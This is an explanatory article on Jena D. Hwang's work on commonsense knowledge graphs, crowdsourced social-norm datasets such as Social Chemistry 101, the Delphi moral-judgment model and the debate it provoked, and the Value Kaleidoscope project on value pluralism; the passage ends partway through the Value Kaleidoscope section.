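# Jena D. Hwang on commonsense, social norms and pluralistic value alignment

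## Jena D. Hwang, Social Chemistry and the case for teaching machines social norms

Jena D. Hwang is a linguist and cognitive scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and a co-author of several early papers on teaching language models how people expect one another to behave. Hwang received a doctorate in linguistics and cognitive science from the University of Colorado Boulder in 2014, with a dissertation that won the Cognitive Science Society's Glushko prize. Much of Hwang's work before and around that time was annotation, which involves labeling text by hand for its meaning. The Association for Computational Linguistics' publication page, *Jena D. Hwang*, lists work on English verb senses from 2007 and later work on prepositions, Korean and Arapaho. A 2014 paper deals with sentences in which a crowd laughs a clown off the stage. Readers understand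 that the clown left, even though "laugh" is not a verb of motion. At Ai2, Hwang joined Mosaic, a team that works on commonsense reasoning, and began studying the unstated knowledge people use to understand sentences.

There is little evidence of Hwang's own views. Hwang's stated aim, on a short personal page, is to understand how people express meaning and to "represent it in ways that will aid machines to reason about the world". The newest papers on that page date from 2023. An undated Hugging Face profile, *jena hwang*, also gives Ai2 as the organisation and includes a paper from April 2025, so Hwang is probably still there. Every paper in dblp's bibliography *Jena D. Hwang*, which runs to July 2024, has co-authors, so the positions below belong to teams. No talk or interview by Hwang seems to be publicly available. Yejin Choi, the last-named author on the main papers of 2020, has been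 the public speaker for this research. Choi's University of Washington page lists a TED talk, a conference keynote and several podcasts.

### What people take for granted

Commonsense knowledge is what people take for granted about the physical and social world and seldom state, such as that a dropped glass breaks or that someone who skipped breakfast runs out of energy. A social norm is a shared, usually unspoken expectation about how people should behave in a situation, such as not running a blender at five in the morning when the neighbours are asleep.

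Both hold only by default. An inference is defeasible if it is reasonable as things stand but new information can weaken or overturn it. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of people sitting around a rectangular table, who are probably having a work meeting, until you learn that they are toddlers. Similarly, the blender rule no longer applies if the neighbours are on holiday.

In their 2020 papers on norms, Hwang and co-authors describe their data as descriptive. "Most people here think it rude to come to dinner empty-handed" is a descriptive judgment, which a survey could check. "It is rude to come to dinner empty-handed", said in earnest, is a normative judgment about what guests ought to do, and no survey can settle whether it is right.

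### The argument for writing norms down

People rarely write down what everybody knows, so a model that learns from text sees many sentences that classify things (a mango is a fruit) and far fewer that explain why somebody who wants a cat might not get one. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) built a large collection of commonsense knowledge on this premise in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, with Hwang as joint first author. They were responding to an optimistic view at the time that language models already had common sense and had made hand-built collections unnecessary.

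ATOMIC 2020 is a knowledge graph of 1.33 million short entries, each linking two phrases by one of 23 relations. For example, one relation links "X runs out of steam" to what X then wants ("to get some energy"), and another links it to the reason ("did not eat breakfast"). More than 100,000 entries record obstacles, such as X wanting to adopt a cat but turning out to be allergic.

To test whether models needed such a graph, the team had them complete entries whose opening phrases were not in the training data, and crowdworkers judged the completions. GPT-2 XL, without training on the graph, gave acceptable answers 36.6% of the time. GPT-3, shown a few examples, reached 73.0%. BART, a model more than 400 times smaller than GPT-3, reached 84.5% after training on the graph. The gap between GPT-2 XL and BART was widest for entries about obstacles, where the judges found 1.3% of GPT-2 XL's answers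 plausible and 85% of BART's.

This supports a more modest claim than it may seem to. The test entries came from the same graph as BART's training data, which favours BART, and a twelve-point lead over a model from 2020 is no evidence about the models of 2026. Hwang and colleagues held that no hand-built graph will ever cover every situation, and they called their conclusions on whether models already encode common sense "mixed". A model may hold the knowledge in its parameters and still fail to express it when prompted. Training on the graph would then do more to help the model express facts it had picked up from text than to supply new ones. Explicit collection would still be useful in that case, but it would not be supplying knowledge the model lacked.

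The case for teaching machines social norms also assumes that machines without them will interact badly with people. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), which Hwang co-wrote, calls adherence to unspoken rules of conduct "a central prerequisite" for machines in social settings. In its example, a restaurant customer who orders rudely still gets food but may offend the staff and get worse service, which shows that reaching a goal and reaching it acceptably are separate skills. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) likewise warns of bad interactions when a system ignores norms. The assumption is plausible, but neither team tested it by putting a machine among people.

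### How Social Chemistry 101 works

Social Chemistry 101 is the collection of norms on which much of the later work rests. Its starting material is 104,000 one-sentence situations from four places:

- 32,000 post titles from r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal admissions;
- 30,000 post titles from r/amitheasshole, where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly;
- 30,000 sentences from ROCStories, a set of short everyday stories;
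- 12,000 headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby.

The team took only the titles from Reddit and left out the forum's verdicts. Crowdworkers then read a situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb for it. Each rule is one sentence that joins a judgment to an action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The team asked workers to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as if to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense without the situation and apply beyond it, so "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" was too specific. Workers also had to avoid repeating an idea or merely reversing it. They produced 292,000 rules of about ten words each, of which 260,000 are unique.

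For example, one situation in the dataset, a title from r/amitheasshole, concerns someone who wants to uninvite a friend from a wedding for disparaging the marriage. Workers first marked the people in the sentence, in this case the friend, and the narrator was included automatically. One rule for this situation is that it is tacky to bar someone from your wedding once you have invited them. A worker then split the rule into its judgment (tacky) and its action (telling someone they can't come after an invitation), and labelled both parts. Forbes and colleagues count twelve attributes, but their text describes the eleven below. The labels in the last column are illustrative and do not come from the dataset.

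| Attribute | What the worker decides | Illustrative label |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the rule | Which person should heed it | Narrator |
| Category | Morality, social norm, advice, or "it is what it is" | Social norm |
| Moral foundation | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity | Loyalty |
| Agreement with the rule | How many people probably agree, in five bands | 75–90% |
| Person of the action | For whom the action is most relevant | Narrator |
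| Taking the action | From explicitly happening to explicitly not | Hypothetical |
| Agency | Something one does or something one undergoes | Does |
| Social judgment | From very bad to very good | Bad |
| Agreement with the judgment | How many people probably agree, in five bands | 75–90% |
| Legality | Legal, tolerated or illegal | Legal |
| Cultural pressure | From strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Pressure against |

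For the social judgment, workers recorded the verdict the rule expressed, even if they disagreed with it. They registered any doubts in their estimate of how many people would agree. A controversial rule can therefore stay in the data, marked as controversial. Judgment and pressure usually go together, but labeling them separately lets the data capture exceptions, such as actions that count as good or bad but that people feel free to take or avoid, and morally neutral actions that draw strong pressure.

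The wedding situation has other rules too. One is that it is reasonable to withdraw an invitation if someone is no longer your friend, and another is that the person who pays for a celebration may invite anyone they want. The rules conflict, and the dataset does not rank them. Such conflicts became the main subject of later work by Hwang and co-authors.

### What the model learned

With these data Forbes and colleagues trained what they call the Neural Norm Transformer, a name for several existing language models that they trained further on the rules. Write *s* for a situation, *r* for a rule, *a* for its action, and *b*<sub>r</sub> and *b*<sub>a</sub> for the labels on each. The full task factors into two parts:

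p(*r*, *a*, *b*<sub>r</sub>, *b*<sub>a</sub> | *s*) = p(*a*, *b*<sub>a</sub> | *r*, *b*<sub>r</sub>, *s*) × p(*r*, *b*<sub>r</sub> | *s*)

The right-hand factor, generating a fitting rule and its labels from a situation, is the interesting one. The other is nearly trivial because a rule already contains its action, so the team hid the rule and had separate models predict the action from the situation alone. They turned each label into a special token, so that a situation, a rule and its labels formed one string, and trained the models to continue such strings in several arrangements. In one, the model generated the labels itself. In a harder one, it had to generate a rule that matched specified labels, such as a rule about fairness that few people would agree with.

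People rated the rules that models generated for situations not in the training data. On a relevance scale from 1 to 3, rules from the model T5 scored 2.78 when it also generated the labels. Rules drawn at random from the dataset scored 1.25, and rules copied from the most similar training situation scored 2.00. The models were less successful at generating rules to match requested labels. GPT-2 XL, the most consistent model on this task, scored 0.90 out of 1 for matching the agency label, but 0.51 for social judgment, 0.42 for cultural pressure and 0.38 for agreement.

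Some of that shortfall may come from the human labels and ratings. When raters checked randomly drawn human rules against those rules' own labels, the match was only 0.57 for social judgment and 0.48 for agreement, so a model could hardly do much better. A copy of GPT-2 XL trained only on the rules scored 1.37 for relevance, barely above random, while the model first trained on ordinary text scored 2.53. Ordinary text had evidently supplied much of what the model needed, which bears on the argument for explicit collection and fits the reading of such datasets as an interface.

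The team also ran the model on 50,000 political headlines. It generated more rules about care and fairness for headlines from left-leaning outlets, and more about loyalty and sanctity for those from right-leaning outlets, a pattern moral psychologists had found by other means. These four correlations are statistically significant but tiny, with none larger than 0.05.

### Rules with exceptions

A ten-word rule leaves out its exceptions. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (2020), Rudinger, Shwartz, Hwang and colleagues studied whether models could supply them. They call a hypothesis defeasible if, given a premise, some further fact consistent with that premise would lead a person to find the hypothesis less likely. Such a fact is a weakener, and a fact that makes the hypothesis more likely is a strengthener.

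For norms, the rule itself is the hypothesis and needs no premise. The team drew about 10,000 rules from Social Chemistry and asked workers to continue each with "especially if" and with "unless". For example, "It is good to respect your parents" becomes stronger if your parents want what is right for you and weaker if they are abusive.

RoBERTa, a model for classifying text, told the two apart almost as well as people did, with 86.2% accuracy on norms compared with their 87.6%. It still reached 71.6% when it saw only the added sentence and not the rule, so part of its success came from the way workers phrase an exception. Writing a fitting sentence was harder, and human judges accepted 68.15% of the sentences GPT-2 XL wrote for norms, compared with 86.60% of those written by people.

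GPT-2 XL could produce a good exception, such as that it is rude to point out someone's weight problem unless you are a nutritionist. But when asked to strengthen "It is wrong to kill an animal", a model offered "You are trying to save the life of a child", which is a good reason for an exception. For roughly a third of the rules, the GPT-2 model gave at least one identical sentence as both a strengthener and a weakener. In these cases, it had found circumstances relevant to the rule but had not determined whether they strengthened or weakened it.

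For a system meant to apply norms, the direction matters most. A machine that has the rule about parents but not its exception will give bad advice to the people who most need good advice. Adding more rules does not fix this, because the possible exceptions are endless. The figures are for models from 2020, but researchers still test newer ones on this skill. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for defeasible reasoning, covers nine models, including GPT-5.1.

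### From rules to conduct

Recognising a norm is different from acting on it. Emelin and colleagues took rules from Social Chemistry and had workers write 12,000 stories around them. Each story has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, an action that fulfils the intention while following the norm, an action that fulfils it while breaking the norm, and a consequence of each action.

The models were again better at judging than at writing. On norms unlike those in training, a classifier distinguished moral from immoral actions with 84% accuracy given only the action, and 92% given the norm as well. Adding the consequence raised accuracy to 99%, but the authors discount that figure because workers tended to write positive consequences for moral actions, so the classifier could rely on tone.

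When a model had to write the action itself, judges found that the action followed or broke the norm as instructed in only 66% of cases. In one story, the norm was that pets belong on a leash, and a man wanted to tire out his dog. In the model's version, he went on a long walk, with no mention of a leash. The team then chained several models together. One drafted actions, another predicted their consequences, and a third revised the action accordingly, with classifiers picking the best candidate at each stage. The rate rose to 89%, and in the revised story the man bought a leash. Knowledge of the norm was not enough to produce fitting actions reliably, but predicting consequences helped. The team says it built the stories to study machine reasoning, not to give advice.

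### Whose norms are they?

A critic could still object that "people" here means a rather small group. Forbes and colleagues report that 137 workers helped build Social Chemistry. Of these, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years, and 55% were women. The situations came from English-language sources, two of them Reddit forums. The 130 writers of Moral Stories were a similar group, with 77% white and 98.5% in the United States.

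Social Chemistry limits its claims to English-speaking cultures in North America and notes that a kiss on the cheek as a greeting may be fine in one place and not in another. The paper also looks for differences among its workers by having 50 of them label each of 400 rules. Women, city dwellers and people in more Democratic states expected wider agreement with the judgments, though the effects were small.

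The caveat is honest, but the rules in the dataset do not include it. A rule is worded as "It is rude to…" and never as "Most of these 137 Americans find it rude to…". A model trained on thousands of such sentences produces output in the same form, so a reader cannot tell whose judgment it reflects. This began to matter in practice when Ai2 researchers reused the rules and stories to train Delphi, a system that answers moral questions from the public.

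Five years later Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, went back to the 400 rules and to the 100 people who had labelled them. They put one of the original questions to 11 language models: what share of people probably agree with this rule? The five answer bands run from 0 to 4, and the measure of fit is the distance between the model's answer and the most common human answer:

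distance = | most common human answer − model's answer |

With the best prompt, most models came within about one band on average. The team then compared the models with different demographic groups. All 11 most closely matched people under 40, people who had never married and people without children. The team also reports a tilt towards higher incomes, but this pattern is less consistent. Eight models most closely matched people earning $75,000 to $100,000, while three, including GPT-4o, most closely matched those earning under $30,000.

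The study's sample was also narrow. All 100 annotators lived in the United States, 83 were white, and 15 were in the $75,000 to $100,000 group. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Because they were general-purpose models trained on all kinds of text, the study cannot show that datasets like Social Chemistry caused the tilt. The results do suggest that the narrowness is not limited to one group of annotators, and that replacing hand-written rules with a large model's general knowledge would not remove it.

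Its most awkward result for Social Chemistry is that the annotators, who came from broadly the same country and culture, agreed no more than chance would produce on how widely shared a given norm is. They scored −0.032 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Outside those 400 rules, Social Chemistry's estimate of agreement mostly comes from a single worker. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, scoring between 0.109 and 0.155, and Galarnyk and colleagues worry that this greater uniformity could squeeze out minority views.

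## Delphi and the dispute over machines that make moral judgments

Delphi is a language model that takes a short description of an action and returns a moral judgment, such as "it's rude". Ai2 released it in October 2021 with a paper and a public demo, and it became a test case in the argument over machine ethics, the attempt to build systems that represent or make moral judgments. Critics responded to that first paper, and a July 2022 revision, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues), replies to them at length. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues), appeared in 2025. Liwei Jiang led the work. Hwang, the second author, contributed to the design and the writing, and ran the main evaluations with Jiang.

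### Building the Norm Bank

The team trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples converted from five existing datasets. The largest source by far is Social Chemistry, a collection of crowdsourced rules of thumb. Moral Stories supplies actions set in short narratives. ETHICS supplies everyday cases that its creators chose for being uncontroversial, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus adds social media posts that annotators had marked as offensive or harmless. Scruples, which contains comparisons between pairs of actions, is used only for a side task.

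By Jiang and colleagues' counts, about 87% of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry, and the conversion turned each rule into several examples. "Change plans if there's a good reason" appears as a statement and as a question, and twice more with a situation attached. Each rule also appears both as written and reversed ("It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend"), so that the model learns to agree with one version and reject the other. The totals suggest roughly 240,000 rules in about six forms each. The 1.7 million items are therefore training examples, which far outnumber the human judgments behind them, and most of those judgments come from the 137 people who built Social Chemistry.

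Delphi was trained in three stages. Google first trained T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, on ordinary text. Other researchers trained it further on commonsense questions to produce UNICORN, which Jiang and colleagues then trained on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. They expected the commonsense stage to help, because a judgment about letting a child touch a socket with a coin depends on knowing what electricity does. But that stage made almost no difference to the scores, and a version trained directly from T5 did equally well on the hardest measure.

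Delphi outputs a class label (1 for good, 0 for a matter of personal discretion, −1 for bad) and a short phrase such as "it's dangerous". If the input is already a moral claim, the label means agreement or disagreement, so "women cannot be scientists" gets a negative label and the phrase "no, women can".

Delphi labeled "killing a bear" as "it's wrong", "killing a bear to save a child" as "it's okay", and "killing a bear to please a child" as "it's wrong". The last two inputs differ by one word, so a model that relied only on positive words like "child" would fail to distinguish them. But Delphi also changed its verdict when the animal was "an ugly bear", and ugliness is not a good reason to judge the killing differently.

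### What the scores measure

The table gives the main results from 2022. The two right-hand columns cover free-form inputs only, and the last one merges "good" and "discretionary" into one class.

| System | Headline score | Three classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% | 80.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 82.8% | 49.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3, 3 examples | 75.2% | 50.0% | 67.8% |
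| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Always the commonest label | – | 40.6% | 66.1% |

The 92.8% is an average of human ratings, with three crowdworkers saying whether each phrase was a plausible judgment. The 60.2% is an average of automatic two-class scores, because GPT-3 without examples produced no phrases to rate. Delphi scores about 96% on that automatic measure, so the mismatch does not favour Delphi. But the test does, because the test items came from the same datasets, in the same formats, as Delphi's 1.4 million training examples. GPT-3's automatic score rose by about 15 points when it was given just 30 of those examples, so some of the gap came from its unfamiliarity with the task.

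A fairer test used 259 situations that the team wrote by hand, adding context step by step. Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly, while GPT-3's best result was 75.4%. This is good evidence that Delphi had learned more than the wording of its training data. But it still made strange errors, such as judging that practising the drums was okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm, and that genocide was okay "if it creates jobs".

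Jiang and colleagues later tested newer models on the Norm Bank. When given no examples, GPT-3.5 reached 79.4% and GPT-4 79.5%. The team concludes that general alignment training does not make a model fully able to predict moral judgments. That may have been true of GPT-4, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a model that has never seen a dataset's conventions will lose points for reasons unrelated to morality. A higher score would not show much about a model's ethical competence either. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests mostly check whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. They doubt that this captures the reasoning a model would need when it advises people or acts for them.

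### Human rights as a test of bias

To measure bias, the team turned 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into templates such as "… have the right to equal pay" and filled the gap in each with each of 213 social groups, producing 8,094 sentences. They assumed that every group has every right and counted any answer that disagreed as bias.

Jiang and colleagues found departures in 1.3% of cases. The rate was 6.07% for socio-economic groups, with poor and homeless people among the worst affected, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the sentences used "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.19%. The team takes this as a sign that the model distinguishes how the world is from how people want it to be. If so, some of the original departures are hard to call bias, because a descriptive model that rejects "poor people have the right to own property" may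 be reflecting how societies treat the poor.

The low rate also seems at odds with the public demo, which soon gave visitors racist, sexist and pro-genocidal outputs, as Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts. The website added a disclaimer within days, and shortly afterwards added terms with three boxes to tick. One likely explanation for the difference is that the test sentences restate a declaration most people endorse, while users could type anything.

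Annotators corrected Delphi's outputs on 78,131 of those users' queries, many about race, gender or other identities, and the team added the corrections to the training data for a new version, Delphi+. Delphi+ had an error rate of 0.68% on the rights test, with no loss of accuracy on the Norm Bank.

### The appeal to Rawls

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for training on opinions instead of writing down principles. First, AI systems could not reliably apply abstract rules to real situations, where rules conflict, as when lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks one rule to keep another. Second, societies have not agreed on moral principles, so engineers who chose some would be imposing their own.

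The team takes its philosophical model from John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed a bottom-up procedure for ethics, in which a theorist would collect many people's judgments on many cases, find the patterns in them, and state those patterns as general principles that extend to new cases. By 1971, in *A Theory of Justice*, he held that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice also correcting popular judgments, since a whole population can share a prejudice. Philosophers call the result of this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium.

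Delphi supplies only the first half, as its developers acknowledge, and arguably less than that. Rawls expected the theorist to write the principles down so that others could inspect and dispute them. Delphi produces new verdicts from old judgments without stating the principles that connect them.

The 2025 article adds a prototype, Delphi-Hybrid, that combines Delphi with explicit moral rules. The system breaks an event such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts and paraphrases, and gets Delphi's verdict on each. It also applies ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". A graph records which verdicts contradict one another, and an optimization step resolves the contradictions into a final verdict. Jiang and colleagues report a gain of 3.7% on morally extreme queries from the demo and a loss of 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The gain matters because wrong answers look worst on extreme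 queries. But the ten rules come from one philosopher, Bernard Gert, so the system relies on principles that someone chose, which the bottom-up method was meant to avoid.

### Is it morality?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) responded to the first Delphi paper a month after its release, in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They objected, among other things, that much of what Delphi learned has nothing to do with morality. For example, its output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is medical advice, and its output for drinking coffee as a Mormon was "you shouldn't", which reports a religious rule. An experiment by Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, supports this objection. They gave Delphi 16 descriptions of behaviour that is odd but harmless, such as putting ketchup all over a Caesar salad. People in an earlier study had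 rated such behaviour 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 as wrong.

Jiang and colleagues replied in 2025 that they had included both moral norms and social conventions, citing recent moral psychology that finds no coherent line between the two. This justifies a broad dataset, but not calling ketchup on a salad wrong, since the people in the earlier study had no trouble telling strange from immoral, and a soy allergy is not a convention at all. The team could also have kept the distinction, because Social Chemistry's workers had labelled each rule as morality, social norm or advice, but it trained Delphi on the judgments without those labels.

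### Can an average be right?

Talat and colleagues object more fundamentally that a sample of opinions, however large, cannot justify a moral verdict. They recall the statistician Francis Galton's account of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. Anyone with a scale can check an ox's weight, but treating morality the same way is, in their view, a category error. Majorities have accepted slavery, and in parts of Europe they still hold hostile views of Roma people. Such views change when people argue against what most others believe, and a model of average opinion leaves no room for that argument.

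They add that disagreement is normal in a description of people's morals but becomes a defect once the description has to yield verdicts. Jiang and colleagues call this philosophically mistaken. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, so conflicting inputs are no obstacle in principle. The team is right about this, although they concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way those philosophers require.

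Jiang and colleagues' answer about truth is weaker. They suggest that if objective moral truths exist, averaging many judgments may approach them, much as averaging many guesses gives a good estimate of the number of marbles in a jar. If none exist, the average is still a first approximation to the morality people have constructed. But the marble analogy repeats the ox analogy, and Talat and colleagues dispute whether morality resembles either. Averaging also removes only errors that point in different directions, so it would not remove the systemic prejudices that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge crowdworkers share.

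### Reports and verdicts

Jiang and colleagues have always called Delphi descriptive, meaning that it models what people think is right. Talat and colleagues argue that a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, so a machine that produces them on request creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers call it or intend.

In their 2022 reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people about their moral views since 1981. The survey publishes the dominant answers for each country, and nobody assumes its staff endorse them. The researchers say Delphi's outputs can be read the same way, and that treating them as binding would require a further argument, which they do not make. They also reject any use of Delphi for moral advice.

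The comparison with a survey fails because a survey gives a country and a percentage, while Delphi's "it's wrong" gives neither. The rules it learned from also lack this information, and the website's disclaimer is missing when the sentence is quoted elsewhere. According to Fraser and colleagues, an early version of the demo responded to "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", while version 1.0.4 responded with "it's acceptable". A 2021 Pew Research poll found 59% of Americans in favour of legal abortion in all or most cases and 39% against. Neither output shows that division, and a software update reversed the verdict. The team's reply would work for a system that reported how opinion divides, which Jiang and colleagues list among the open problems.

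Even then, as Fraser and colleagues point out, 70% of annotators approving of an action would not settle whether a machine should do it. In the Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey about self-driving cars, most respondents preferred that the car hit an overweight person rather than an athlete, but hardly anyone would program a car to follow that preference.

Talat and colleagues also ask who is responsible for a verdict. Crowdworkers could be held accountable for their own judgments, but they don't control the new verdicts a model derives from them, and the model is not an agent that could take responsibility. The team replies that humans should decide whether, when and how to apply Delphi, and that it supports regulation against misuse, but the team does not say which humans. The reply also fits poorly with the uses the team recommends, in which Delphi works inside other systems.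 In one test, Delphi chose among candidate sentences from a story-writing model, and the stories' ratings for qualities such as care and fairness were 12 to 31% higher than with the best alternative. A user of such a system reads the story without seeing the verdicts that shaped it. Talat and colleagues would rather build in specific protections, and they note that a seat belt prevents injuries without any understanding of ethics.

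### Whose principles did Delphi pick up?

If Delphi generalizes to new cases, it must have learned some principles, and Fraser and colleagues tried to identify them. They tested version 1.0.4 of the demo, a later system than the one Talat and colleagues examined, though both groups worked from the 2021 paper. They rewrote three psychological questionnaires as inputs for Delphi, wording most items in several ways to reduce the effect of phrasing.

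Delphi's outputs fairly consistently ranked personal autonomy above religious and communal duties, and care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. They agreed with every item saying that all people's welfare counts equally, and with none saying that one may harm some people for the greater good. One exception was the verdict on diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, which was "it's ok", although the verdict on pushing a man off a bridge for the same purpose was "not ok". Another was that the outputs condemned all five of a set of disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dead dog, which people who put autonomy first tend to excuse.

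Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi mostly reflects the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably did most of the annotation. Their evidence about the annotators' politics is indirect, since it comes from studies of crowdworkers in general. Their conclusion still counts against the first Delphi paper, which presented its data as representing diverse moral judgments. Talat and colleagues had counted 16 uses of the word "diverse" in that paper but found no evidence that the annotators were diverse.

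The team conceded to its critics on whose morality Delphi represents. The 2025 abstract describes Delphi as a system that predicts the judgments of "US participants", and Jiang and colleagues say that the Norm Bank comes mainly from educated, white American crowdworkers. They also addressed the complaint that computer scientists were reinventing ethics on their own. Regina Rini, a philosopher, joined the team for the 2022 revision and guided its use of ethical theory. The team has the stronger argument about conflicting inputs, but it has not answered the objections about averages, verdicts and responsibility.

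### Asking before judging

Talat and colleagues also objected that Delphi judges a snippet of text without knowing the circumstances. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) address this in *ClarifyDelphi*, citing Talat and colleagues on the need for context. ClarifyDelphi asks the user a question before it gives a verdict. The difficulty is choosing a useful question. If the user describes offering someone a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is much more useful than "When did you offer it?" because the person could be a colleague or a toddler.

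The team turned this idea into a training signal. One model proposes a question about a situation. A second invents two answers, one that would strengthen the default judgment and one that would weaken it, the two directions of defeasible inference. A third merges each answer with the situation into a single sentence ("offering a cup of coffee to a toddler"). Delphi then assigns each sentence probabilities for bad, ok and good. The reward for the question is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

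reward = JSD(P<sub>weakened</sub> ‖ P<sub>strengthened</sub>)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model towards questions with higher rewards. That model was first trained on human examples. Five crowdworkers each wrote a question for 6,425 situations. They rarely wrote the same one, so a situation usually has several good questions.

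Raters evaluated questions about 500 new situations by saying whether they could think of one answer that would support their own verdict and another that would overturn it. They could think of both for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, a modest improvement over the 37% for the next best method, which always asked a "why" question. The figure for the same question model without reinforcement learning was 34%.

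Pyatkin and colleagues also counted how often the invented answers flipped Delphi's own verdict, and the results show a weakness in the reward. With ClarifyDelphi's questions, the verdict flipped 25% of the time. A rival method, which generated many questions and kept the one with the highest divergence, reached 33%, yet raters found both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. An answer that changes Delphi's verdict would therefore not always change a person's, and a system trained on those changes also learns Delphi's mistakes.

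The method meets the objection about missing context as far as a few words of text can. Conversations stop after three questions because later ones become less relevant and more repetitive, and Delphi then returns a single verdict as before. The added context helps when people disagree because they imagine different circumstances, but not when they agree on every circumstance and still weigh honesty against kindness differently.

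## Value Kaleidoscope: representing values that conflict

Honesty counts against telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, and the friend's well-being counts for it. A single verdict from a system like Delphi does not show either consideration. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset and a model that list such considerations separately. Hwang is the third of the paper's thirteen authors, who also include the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas.

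### Value pluralism

Value pluralism is the view that several correct values can conflict without one cancelling the others. On this view, someone who lies to spare a friend may choose well and still give up something that matters. Monists instead think every value reduces to a single one, such as happiness. Pluralism also differs from relativism, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another. Sorensen and colleagues take no firm position in this debate. They draw on pluralism for a practical reason: a model trained on many people's judgments fits the average by default, which hides conflicts between values.

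Value Kaleidoscope sorts considerations into values, rights and duties. A value is a good or ideal that people pursue, such as happiness or justice. A right is a claim against other people or society. A duty is an obligation that holds whether or not one wants to fulfil it, and that competing concerns do not easily override. If someone robs to eat, for example, the value of survival supports the robbery, while the victim's right to property and the duty to uphold the law count against it.

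### How the team built ValuePrism

The dataset, ValuePrism, starts from 1.3 million queries that people typed into the Delphi demo between 2021 and 2023 and agreed to let researchers use. The team filtered out questions and entries that were not actions or were unrelated to morality, and cut toxic or sexual content to about 5%. This left 31,000 situations. Many look like attempts to test a machine, though Sorensen and colleagues call them real-life situations. The largest cluster has 732 entries about stealing bread to relieve hunger, and others concern killing bears or mosquitoes and the trolley problem.

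The team then prompted GPT-4 to list every value, right and duty that people might consider relevant to each situation, including ones that oppose each other. For each item, GPT-4 also wrote a short explanation and a label for whether the item supports the action, opposes it or could do either. This produced 218,000 items (97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties), or about seven per situation, and cost $1,043.80.

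Three crowdworkers checked each item for a tenth of the situations. They could approve a value they did not share if they thought someone could reasonably hold it. All three approved 91% of the items and 87% of the support-or-oppose labels. Individually, they approved 97% of the items. If three people each reject 3% of items at random, all three will approve about 91%, so the workers hardly agreed on which items were bad. The check supports the overall quality of the data but does little to identify the errors.

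### From a situation to a set of values

The team trained a model, Kaleido, on ValuePrism to do four tasks. Given the lie to a friend, Kaleido can generate a consideration such as honesty, judge whether a consideration is relevant (honesty is, but economic well-being is not), judge whether the consideration supports or opposes the lie, and explain the connection in a sentence. The standard version has 3 billion parameters.

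For the relevance task, the correct examples were items GPT-4 had listed for a situation, and the incorrect ones came from other situations. A high relevance score therefore means GPT-4 would probably have listed the item. On 700 items, the correlations between these scores and people's judgments were only 0.25 to 0.31.

To produce a varied list, the full system generates 100 candidates, discards those with low relevance scores, and removes any that closely resemble a more relevant one. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a dissertation that includes this work, illustrates the process with biking to work instead of driving. The system drops "non-discrimination" as irrelevant and "contribute to a cleaner environment" as a near-repeat of "be environmentally responsible". Sorensen and colleagues' code page for *Value Kaleidoscope* gives this output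 for the same situation:

| Kind | Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | To be environmentally responsible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right | To decide how one travels | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Value | Environmental sustainability | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Value | Health and fitness | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right | To a clean environment | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
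| Duty | To obey traffic laws | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Value | Convenience | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Duty | To promote health | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The team also gives a formula for turning such a list into an overall judgment of an action *a*:

V(*a*) = Σ R(*v* | *a*) × V(*v* | *a*)

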